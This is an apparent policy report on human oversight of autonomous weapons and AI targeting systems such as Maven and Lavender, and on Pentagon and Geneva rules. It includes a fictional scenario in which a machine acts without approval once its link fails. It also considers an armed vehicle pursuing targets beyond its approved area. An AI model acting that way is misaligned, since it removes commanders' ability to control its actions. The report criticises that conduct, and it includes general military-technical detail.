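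Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that no deaths from those tests have been reported. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with Fedorov's account. The same article discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim, which Kyiv has not confirmed, that an earlier test took place with no human oversight.

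### What the drone does when the link drops

While the link to X-Drone's quadcopter works, a person can veto each attack. If the link fails, the drone might fly home or choose whom to attack on its own, depending on a setting. The table compares the main fallback options. The drawbacks and risks it lists are inferred from how each option works, because no published trial compares them.

| Fallback | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
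|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The attack fails, and the drone must save enough battery to get back | Low, apart from a crash on the way |
| Circle and wait for the link | Uses up the battery and exposes the drone to fire | It may come down anywhere when the battery runs out |
| Self-destruct | Loses the drone every time | The explosion happens wherever the link fails, unless the drone first flies to a safe place |
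| Continue to the marked target | Little, unless the target has moved or lost its value | Nobody can stop the attack if people arrive |
| Continue and choose a target | Little, if the software recognises targets well | No person has judged the target at all |

Having to return halves the range at which a cheap, single-use drone can attack, so one that can fly 20 kilometres can reach only targets within 10. The drone also needs to find its way home, and the jamming that cut the link may have blocked satellite navigation too.

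The enemy can control when a drone's fallback behavior starts by jamming its link to the operator. Jamming stops every attack if all drones are programmed to abort when they lose the link. If they are programmed to continue instead, the operator can no longer call off a strike, which puts people near the target at risk. An army under attack will usually prefer drones that continue.

A drone's response to losing contact can differ between phases of a flight. CSIS describes a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, VGI-9, with a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed zone. The pilot regains control on the far side and only then looks for a target. While crossing the zone, the drone isn't committed to an attack, although it is armed and nobody is steering it.

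A designer could apply the same idea after lock-on by letting the drone finish its attack only if the link drops within, say, 15 seconds of impact, and making it turn away otherwise. This would defeat the 300-metre jammer in the example above, because the drone covers the last 300 metres in 12 seconds. It would also cap the unsupervised time at 15 seconds instead of 80. Jammers with a longer reach would still stop the attack, and the drone would need somewhere safe to go after turning away.

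### Weapons that wait for a target

A loitering munition can circle for a long time before it attacks, so being able to call it off matters more than it does for a short dive. Harpy and Harop, two Israeli weapons from the same manufacturer, differ in how much control an operator has. Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, flies to an area and searches for radar signals that match its stored list. When it detects one, it dives at the source without anyone approving the individual target. The later Harop carries a camera and a data link, and an operator selects the target, can break off the dive, and can send the weapon back to circling.

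Harpy's task, attacking radars, suits a machine better than most targeting does because a military radar transmits a distinctive signal, which is easier to recognise than a truck under a tarpaulin. Harpy also needs no link to an operator, which is useful against air defences that are likely to have jammers nearby. But the signal doesn't show who is next to the radar, and a crew can park a radar beside a block of flats.

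Harop's operator can check the target before attacking and again during the dive. This also has military value, because calling off a bad attack saves the weapon for a better one. The operator can do this only while the link works. If Harop's crew chose to let it continue an attack after losing contact, its last seconds would be as unsupervised as Harpy's.

### Limits set before launch

When nobody can intervene during an attack, people can still restrict it beforehand by limiting the type of target, the area, the time the weapon stays active and the number of attacks it may make. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian developer's system can already fly without communication to find and destroy targets within a specified zone. Diplomats in Geneva have been negotiating over such limits.

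Suppose a weapon searches an area for military trucks. Forty civilian vehicles an hour drive through, and the software mistakes one in 200 of them for a target. If the weapon stays active for six hours, it scans 240 civilian vehicles and makes 1.2 such mistakes on average. If it switches off after 20 minutes, it scans about 13 and makes 0.07. A smaller area with less traffic reduces the number further. Limiting the weapon to one attack prevents it from repeating an error, but does not make that attack more likely to be correct.

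These limits can therefore replace some human supervision. They work best where little changes and few civilians are present, such as at a minefield's edge or on the open sea. An Aegis captain relies on the same principle when restricting automatic fire to low, fast tracks from one direction, although a crew is still watching.

The limit on target type is the hardest to define. The developer's software can recognise infantry, tanks and air defence systems, and also civilian cars and minivans. An army could switch off the civilian categories, but soldiers use vans too. The footage that Axe reproduces shows the Hornet hitting a Russian van. Recognising a vehicle as a van doesn't establish whether it is carrying ammunition or a family.

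Limits set before launch cannot adjust if people enter the area, soldiers surrender or a ceasefire begins. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, who study the ethics and law of war, argue in Asia Times (2026) that the law requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each attack. They regard this as a qualitative judgement that technical accuracy cannot replace. A commander can make it before launch when the target is a ship in empty water, but a judgement about an attack on a street may be wrong a minute later.

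The Zaporizhzhia drone was limited to attacking one kind of object at one petrol station. These limits protected nobody, because its operators had chosen a civilian site. Limits on what a weapon may aim at also do not determine where it comes down when it fails, and this drone crashed into a wall on the way to the station.

### "Meaningful human command"

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) conclude that armed forces should stop treating the ability to intervene as the test of human control, and propose "meaningful human command" instead. They borrow the phrase from Devitt, but their version gives the machine more freedom than Devitt's advance control directives do. A commander states the mission's purpose, intended result and limits, and the machine works out how to achieve that result. It could also pass parts of the task to other machines.

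Hepworth and colleagues argue that a system that depends on continuous contact gives the enemy a communications link to attack, and that it cannot be controlled continuously where contact is impossible. They add that waiting for a person gives up the speed that was the reason for automating. Armies also already delegate decisions. Under "mission command", a practice with Prussian roots, officers tell subordinates what to achieve and trust them to decide how, often out of contact. Responsibility stays with the chain of command, and Hepworth and colleagues think it can stay there when the subordinate is a machine.

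Others have criticized the phrase "meaningful human control," which Hepworth and colleagues want to replace. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames it for much of the deadlock in international talks, and Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that many people find it vague. Hepworth and colleagues are also right that a rule requiring a permanent link would be impractical in a war like Ukraine's. But their own definition of meaningful human control requires enough awareness, enough time to decide, and a way to intervene, without requiring anyone to steer. The first two remain useful even when the link is unreliable.

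In a fictional story that illustrates the proposal, an unarmed ground vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle requests approval, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

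The ambulance switched from asking permission to acting first and reporting later because nobody could answer. This is sensible when waiting could kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. An armed vehicle that followed the same logic might pursue a target beyond its approved area as soon as an enemy jammed its link.

The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker than it looks. A lieutenant out of contact can see that a building is full of children, doubt the order, refuse it, and be tried for a wrong decision. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, which mission command relies on, does not apply to machines. They rate machines as able to follow a commander's intent and show bounded initiative, where an earlier assessment by the researcher Robert Bunker answered "yes and no". They support the higher rating partly with the story, which they wrote so that the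 machine would understand its orders.

Campaigners object to the claim about responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control over the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) supports a Geneva draft that includes a responsible chain of command as one of several components of human control and judgement. On that view, command supplements control but does not replace it. A chain of command identifies who is responsible for an attack but does not give anyone a way to stop it, as in Koch's example of a frigate's automatic defences.

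Hepworth and colleagues' approach requires communication, and they want the machine to confirm its orders and report on its plans. Much of that can happen before departure, so the proposal is most convincing as a way to prepare a mission. For use with weapons, it would have to distinguish limits the machine may exceed, such as travel time, from limits it must obey when the link is down, such as where it may attack. An armed vehicle built that way would sometimes stop short of a legitimate target, and nobody would be able to tell it to continue.

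## AI targeting systems and human approval in large numbers

An officer at headquarters can refuse a target on a screen despite jamming. The officer also has more time than an air defence crew, because most buildings can still be struck an hour later. The difficulty is the number of targets. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, this was ten times what was possible before such software.

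US commanders describe the arrangement as management by consent, in which a person approves each strike. The value of that approval depends on how much attention the person gives each target.

### From sensor data to a strike

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the process that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps rehearsed while it developed Maven. Staff find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out those they may not lawfully attack, set priorities, assign weapons and fire. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes similar functions in combat. The table combines these accounts with CSIS's. Its last column, on where a person could intervene, is an inference.

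| Step | What the software does | Where a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Puts drone, satellite, radar and signals data on one map | Question a source that is old or missing |
| Detect and identify | Draws a box around a possible target in an image | Reject the label |
| Propose targets | Lists targets by type and ranks them by importance | Remove a target from the list |
| Check legality | Passes the request and its data up the chain of command | Refuse, or ask for more evidence |
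| Choose a weapon | Ranks available units by time, distance and fuel | Choose another weapon, or none |
| Strike | Sends the order | Withhold the order |
| Assess the damage | Stores the results and can produce a new target list | Halt further strikes after an error |

Some weapons give humans another chance to intervene after launch. Operators can redirect the Tactical Tomahawk to a new target in flight, for example, which matters because attackers have a legal duty to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

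The person who gives final approval sees only what the earlier steps have passed on. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that focusing on the last step draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data. An outdated map entry can be treated as fact at every later step.

A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but someone still had to establish who was in it while the raid was under way. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that it killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

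### Maven's speed and staffing

Project Maven began in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. Google withdrew the next year after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. By 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

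The best-known staffing figure comes from army exercises in which, Probasco reports, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Joe O'Callaghan, the officer who led this work, has given a smaller saving for planning a whole operation on the scale of the Iraq war. He said it took one-tenth of the staff, according to Hvylya, citing The Economist. Units in the exercises fired at practice targets, so the comparison measures efficiency and provides little evidence about how often a cell of 20 would approve a strike on a civilian building.

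Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since. Soldiers in the exercises noticed it getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it, but a reviewer with only seconds for each image might not notice the decline.

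Army leaders hoped that Maven would let them make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the cell did nothing else, one person could spend 72 seconds on each decision. If two people had to agree on every target, each would have 36 seconds per target.

Since late 2024, Maven has also included large language models, which let staff query the data in ordinary language and ask for possible courses of action. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that the language models made it a further five times faster, though these figures don't measure accuracy.

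Anthropic's Claude filled this role until the company's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. CSIS reports that Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

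A new model may make different mistakes, so reviewers who had learned when to doubt the old one would have to learn again.

### What is known about Maven in the Iran war

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools were shortening processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). In May Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets.

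In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) writes that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and, elsewhere, that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. These figures may describe different parts of the process, since a search that takes seconds can feed into coordination that takes hours. If so, there may have been much more time for review than the first figure suggests. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent examining a target.

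Press reports claim more than the official statements do. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Brian Hudson's opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), states that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that it displayed a target people already knew about.

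The claim that AI caused the high pace is still an inference. Al-Monitor (2026) assumed that Maven had played a central role, although the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the number of targets was not necessarily due to AI. Planners can also list and review fixed sites long before a war, so a thousand strikes in a day do not imply that people gave a thousand approvals that day.

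On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found American forces responsible. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school.

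Officials told The New York Times that the strike on the school was probably caused by human error, not new technology. Later reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Common Dreams reports that Democrats in Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so AI's role is unknown.

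If the map was the cause, a reviewer would have needed a source that did not depend on it, such as recent images of the site, to save the school. Studying the same map for longer would not have been enough.

### Lavender and Gospel

The most specific claims about review time concern Israel's war in Gaza. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people, as Common Dreams explains. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. His investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call relied on unnamed intelligence officers.

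One officer said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to Longreads (2024), this officer normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Early in the war, the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also repeats +972's claim that the army tolerated a misidentification rate of about 10 percent. At that rate, a list of 10,000 people would include about 1,000 who were misidentified, and confirming that a target was male would not catch any of the men among them.

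In its response to The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

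The military and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender is, but they may both be right about the review, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly consistent and raises the question of what happens after the machine's initial screening. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. The military could strengthen its case by publishing how long reviews took and how many proposed targets analysts rejected, but its response includes neither figure.

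In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, a quick approval is harmful not only because it can miss an error, but also because it leaves a record that looks like a considered judgement.

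### How long careful review would take

Checking 100 targets for 20 seconds each takes 33 minutes. At 10 minutes each, it takes almost 17 hours. The table applies the same arithmetic to the Iran war, using the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. The review times are hypothetical for that war, since the 20-second figure comes from Gaza.

| Time per target | 100 targets | 342 targets (average day in Iran) | 1,000 targets (first day) |
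|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 2 minutes | 3.3 hours | 11.4 hours | 33 hours |
| 10 minutes | 16.7 hours | 57 hours | 167 hours |

Even at this scale, a modest number of people could spend ten minutes checking each target. A reviewer who works a 12-hour shift and stays below the 70 percent threshold for busy time has up to 8.4 hours for checks, enough for 50 targets. An average day would then need seven reviewers, and the first day 20. Reviewing every target twice, separately, would double those numbers, and checking targets that are then rejected would add to the work. Even so, the total would be far below the 2,000 people in the Iraq war's cell.

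Air defence crews cannot gain time by adding reviewers, because they must act before each incoming missile hits. The same is true of some ground targets, such as a missile launcher that may drive away within minutes. When the check on a fixed building is rushed, the cause is usually a decision about staffing or pace.

### Who relies too much on AI?

Extra time helps only if reviewers are willing to doubt the machine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment on this willingness with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They first answered alone, and could then change their answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Some descriptions presented the adviser as highly competent, others only as tested.

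People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, overconfidence and how the adviser was described also affected people's choices.

The participants were ordinary adults and no lives depended on their answers, so trained analysts might behave differently. But the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make staff trust it more without making them better at spotting errors. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had over 1.2 million users and had delivered training to more than 30,000 people, equivalent to about 2.5 percent of its users. Most of these users don't work on targeting, but the figures show that AI use can far exceed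 training.

Paul Lushenko has run survey experiments with officers at US war colleges, asking how much they would trust or support AI-enabled weapons in various scenarios. These experiments measure attitudes, but an officer who expresses sensible doubts in a survey may still approve the fiftieth target of a shift without reading the file. Testing for this would require giving serving analysts realistic files that contain errors known to the researchers.

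### Is approval a formality?

Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House worries that human approval could become "a mere formality", Klare reports. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each package of intelligence. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Bode thinks the human in the loop risks being "ornamental rather than meaningful", because rules that require one often ignore people's limits and how machines influence their behaviour.

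CSIS takes the more favourable view that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. This could work on Cukor's figures, in which a person spent 3 percent of each hour, or 1.8 minutes, on analysis. If software gathered all the information, the same person could spend the full hour on one target, or 1.8 minutes on each of 33 targets.

Commanders decide how to use the time that software saves. Feldstein says they currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Some of the speed serves purposes that don't require anyone to approve an attack, such as faster warnings that can save an aircrew. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports a general's claim that AI cut the time to get intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

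A campaign may also need slower review as it goes on and fewer real targets remain. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Suppose software searches an area with 1,000 military sites and 20,000 civilian buildings, finds 95 percent of the military sites, and wrongly flags one civilian building in 1,000. At first it proposes 950 real targets and 20 false ones, so about 2 percent of its proposals are wrong. Once only 100 military sites remain, it proposes 95 real targets and, unless someone has removed them, the same 20 false ones. About 17 percent are now wrong, so a reviewer who learned to trust the list in the first week would trust it too much.

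There is little evidence that faster targeting has protected civilians. Shabibi examined Maven's introduction in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The article's headline links Maven to an increase in harm, but Maven's role in individual strikes is largely secret, so other changes in the air campaign could explain the rise.

Software could help more with hard cases if its users asked it to look for reasons not to fire. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised his men to engage, and two American soldiers were wounded. He opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks AI might have changed the outcome by flagging contradictions between the sources. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian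 harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them.

### Making routine approval harder

An armed force could limit how many targets one person reviews. Four targets an hour at 10 minutes each would keep a reviewer busy 67 percent of the time, just below the 70 percent threshold. That threshold comes from studies of other tasks, so the right limit for target review is uncertain. A quota of 50 targets a day, by contrast, would give the officer who must supply them a reason to see each rejection as lost work.

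A forced delay gives people time to think, but they may not use it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people wait for an AI's advice, request it, or answer before seeing it. In an online task about the nutrition of meals, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than showing an explanation did, though people liked them less. For targeting, the most promising version would have reviewers write down what they think a site is before seeing the software's label.

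Showing the software's uncertainty can also help. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continuous updates on the aid's confidence were more likely to reverse a bad decision, and stalled less often. But software can give a wrong answer a high confidence rating, for example when it matches a building to an outdated record of a military base. The display should also show when someone last confirmed what the building was.

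A second reviewer helps most when working independently of the first. If each misses 20 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4 percent get past both. If both rely on the same wrong map, the second may catch nothing the first missed. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in a 2010 review that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions to check do not reliably prevent it. Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners agreed and were wrong. The second reviewer should use different sources and should not see the first reviewer's answer or the software's.

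Planted test cases are meant to help people stay alert for rare errors. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for particular objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare ones. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

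A targeting staff could add known civilian sites to the target list and count how many the reviewers approve, with a separate block to prevent any planted site from being sent to a weapon. This would measure freedom of intervention directly, but it would need many cases, because a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14 percent of them in the long run. The planted cases would also have to include different kinds of error, because a reviewer who spots a mislabelled truck may still approve a target based on an outdated map.

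Lewis puts the most weight on checking results after a strike, because a force that doesn't cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Hudson goes further and wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A pause gives the enemy time to move or rebuild, but it could stop the same fault from causing another strike. If an old record led to the attack on the Minab school, other records of the same age may be wrong too, and staff could check those before approving the next target list.

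## What military directives and the Geneva talks require

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a targeting staff must stop a strike if it discovers that an old map has put a school on its target list. The article does not settle whether an armed force must keep the means to stop a weapon it has already launched. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a US Senate bill and the international talks in Geneva give different answers to that question.

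### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible before an attack to check that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call the attack off if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Once the attack is under way, the attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the harm would be excessive.

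The duty to call off a mistaken attack covers artillery too, but a crew that learns of a mistake after firing cannot stop the shell. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, words the customary version as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack.

On a narrow reading, the duty to call off an attack lasts only as long as someone can still stop the weapon. But Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. If two drones could do the same job and only one has a working link, the duty to minimise harm is a reason to choose the one its crew can call off. That argument is weaker if the enemy is jamming the area, because the link would probably fail anyway.

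The length of the attack matters too. Suppose civilian vehicles reach a target area at random, one every 20 minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives during an attack is:

chance of an arrival = 1 − e^(−length of attack / average gap between arrivals)

A crew firing a shell that flies for 30 seconds has about a 2.5 percent chance of facing a situation in which the law would require them to cancel the attack. For a drone that searches for ten minutes, the chance is 39 percent.

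In Geneva, during the last week of the expert talks in late summer 2026, Norway's delegate argued that Article 57 requires "constant care", and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. In Norway's view, a judgement made before activation can be enough, but is not always. These remarks come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a computer-generated transcript that may get individual words wrong.

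The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol. They accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but Article 57 does not bind them as treaty law.

### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense issued the current version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called the term flexible and said the right level can differ between weapons, situations and functions of the same weapon.

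A commander can exercise judgement over the use of force without approving each target, by deciding to send a weapon against a certain kind of target, in a certain area, for a limited time. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It also sets out how the Pentagon approves such weapons, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack.

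Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or saturation attacks, provided the systems target objects and not people. This exemption suits the automatic modes of air defence systems.

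Four provisions bear directly on freedom of intervention. The right column is an interpretation of what each one leaves open.

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-supervised weapons | Operators can stop engagements before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur | The weapon may hit something by mistake before anyone stops it |
| Time and area | The weapon completes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it ends the engagement or seeks operator input. | There is no maximum for either |
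| Lost links | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not select new targets after losing contact | It may finish attacking a target that a person selected |
| Controls | Trained operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | A weapon may have no link after launch |

The directive's wording on operator-supervised weapons is weaker than it first appears because it defines them in terms of limiting damage. That definition suits a system that fires many times and that an operator can halt after an error. It gives less protection to the first aircraft the system misidentifies. Lieutenant White was killed by a single launch, so halting later launches would not have saved him.

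The rule on lost links applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Bumblebee that lost contact while diving at a warehouse would comply, because its crew had chosen the building. A drone that starts selecting its own targets when the link fails would not, though its makers could still submit it for senior review as an autonomous weapon.

In the summer of 2026 the 2023 directive still set the Pentagon's standard, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The organisation around it is changing faster. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start operating by October 2027. Its mission statement concerns building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, as quoted in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines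 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Supplying more weapons faster would give the directive's reviewers more designs to examine.

### What the Senate committee would add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow their adoption. Its text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spells out what the phrase requires. As Arms Control Today summarises it, systems would have to:

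- allow human operators to supervise them
- include methods for intervention or termination
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The directive already sets some of these requirements for particular kinds of weapon. The Senate text would make the ability to intervene a general legal requirement, which the Pentagon could not change by issuing a new directive. It would also write the existing review process into law.

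Monitoring data would give operators some of the information they need to intervene, and a method of termination would give them the control. But the summary contains nothing about how much time operators must have or how many systems one person may supervise. Patriot crews in 2003 had a screen, a veto and a way to abort an interceptor in flight, so a similar system could meet most of the listed requirements and still leave its crew unable to intervene well.

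Manual control is also a doubtful fallback for some weapons. A drone pilot who regains control can steer away from a target, but an air defence crew facing several missiles cannot do the calculations by hand. The safest fallback for such a system might be to stop firing at uncertain tracks while continuing to fire at clear ones.

The record-keeping rule could matter most after a mistaken strike, such as the one on the school in Minab. If the rule covered targeting software, investigators could check which data were used to put a building on the target list. The committee also wants a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which are especially useful because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Crews had reported close calls between Patriot and friendly aircraft in 1991, twelve years before a Patriot shot down the Tornado.

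The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee would also ban the use of autonomy and AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the ban would not cover choosing nuclear targets.

The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Congress was still working on the annual defence bill in early December 2026, so these provisions were not yet law.

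### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems, without deciding whether it would be binding.

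The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, describes these as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. It prohibits using them if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. It also includes the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists measures through which states should provide it:

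- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the system without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

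"And/or" makes a large difference to the operator because it means a timer is enough, even if people can't switch the weapon off. If the draft had "and", every weapon would need both a way for people to switch it off and a way to stop itself. A timer limits how long a mistake can continue, but it can't respond to a school bus that arrives before the time runs out.

If a system changes its own task without notifying anyone, an operator with a stop button may still see no reason to intervene. The clause on mission parameters addresses this danger, but it bars only "significant" changes, so the ambulance's small detour in Hepworth and colleagues' story would probably be allowed. An armed vehicle that followed a target out of its approved area would also break the limit on area.

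The draft also says states should give the people who use these weapons understandable interfaces and training, test the weapons in realistic simulations, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Most of these measures are worded with "should" rather than "must", and none sets a numerical standard.

### Must someone always be able to step in?

In the last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over an Irish proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

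Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. In air defence, a person would have only seconds and could not intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack. It argued that an autonomous weapon may have an advantage because its onboard software can still abort after that point.

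Finland's point is fair for a weapon whose software recognises a civilian vehicle and turns away. But if the software mistakes a bus for a military vehicle, much as the Patriot computer misidentified the Tornado, the weapon will not abort on its own.

Norway supported much of Ireland's wording but denied that the wording required constant control. Norway read it to mean that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at a certain moment, the person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A careful commander could use a weapon that gives no way to act on that care.

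This is close to the difference between authority and freedom of intervention. Norway's version would be much more demanding for a weapon that searches a busy area for an hour than for a shell-like dive of a few seconds, when people have little time to learn anything new. It does not fully address Singapore's point, because an air defence crew may have to judge a track in seconds, which is too little time to judge it well.

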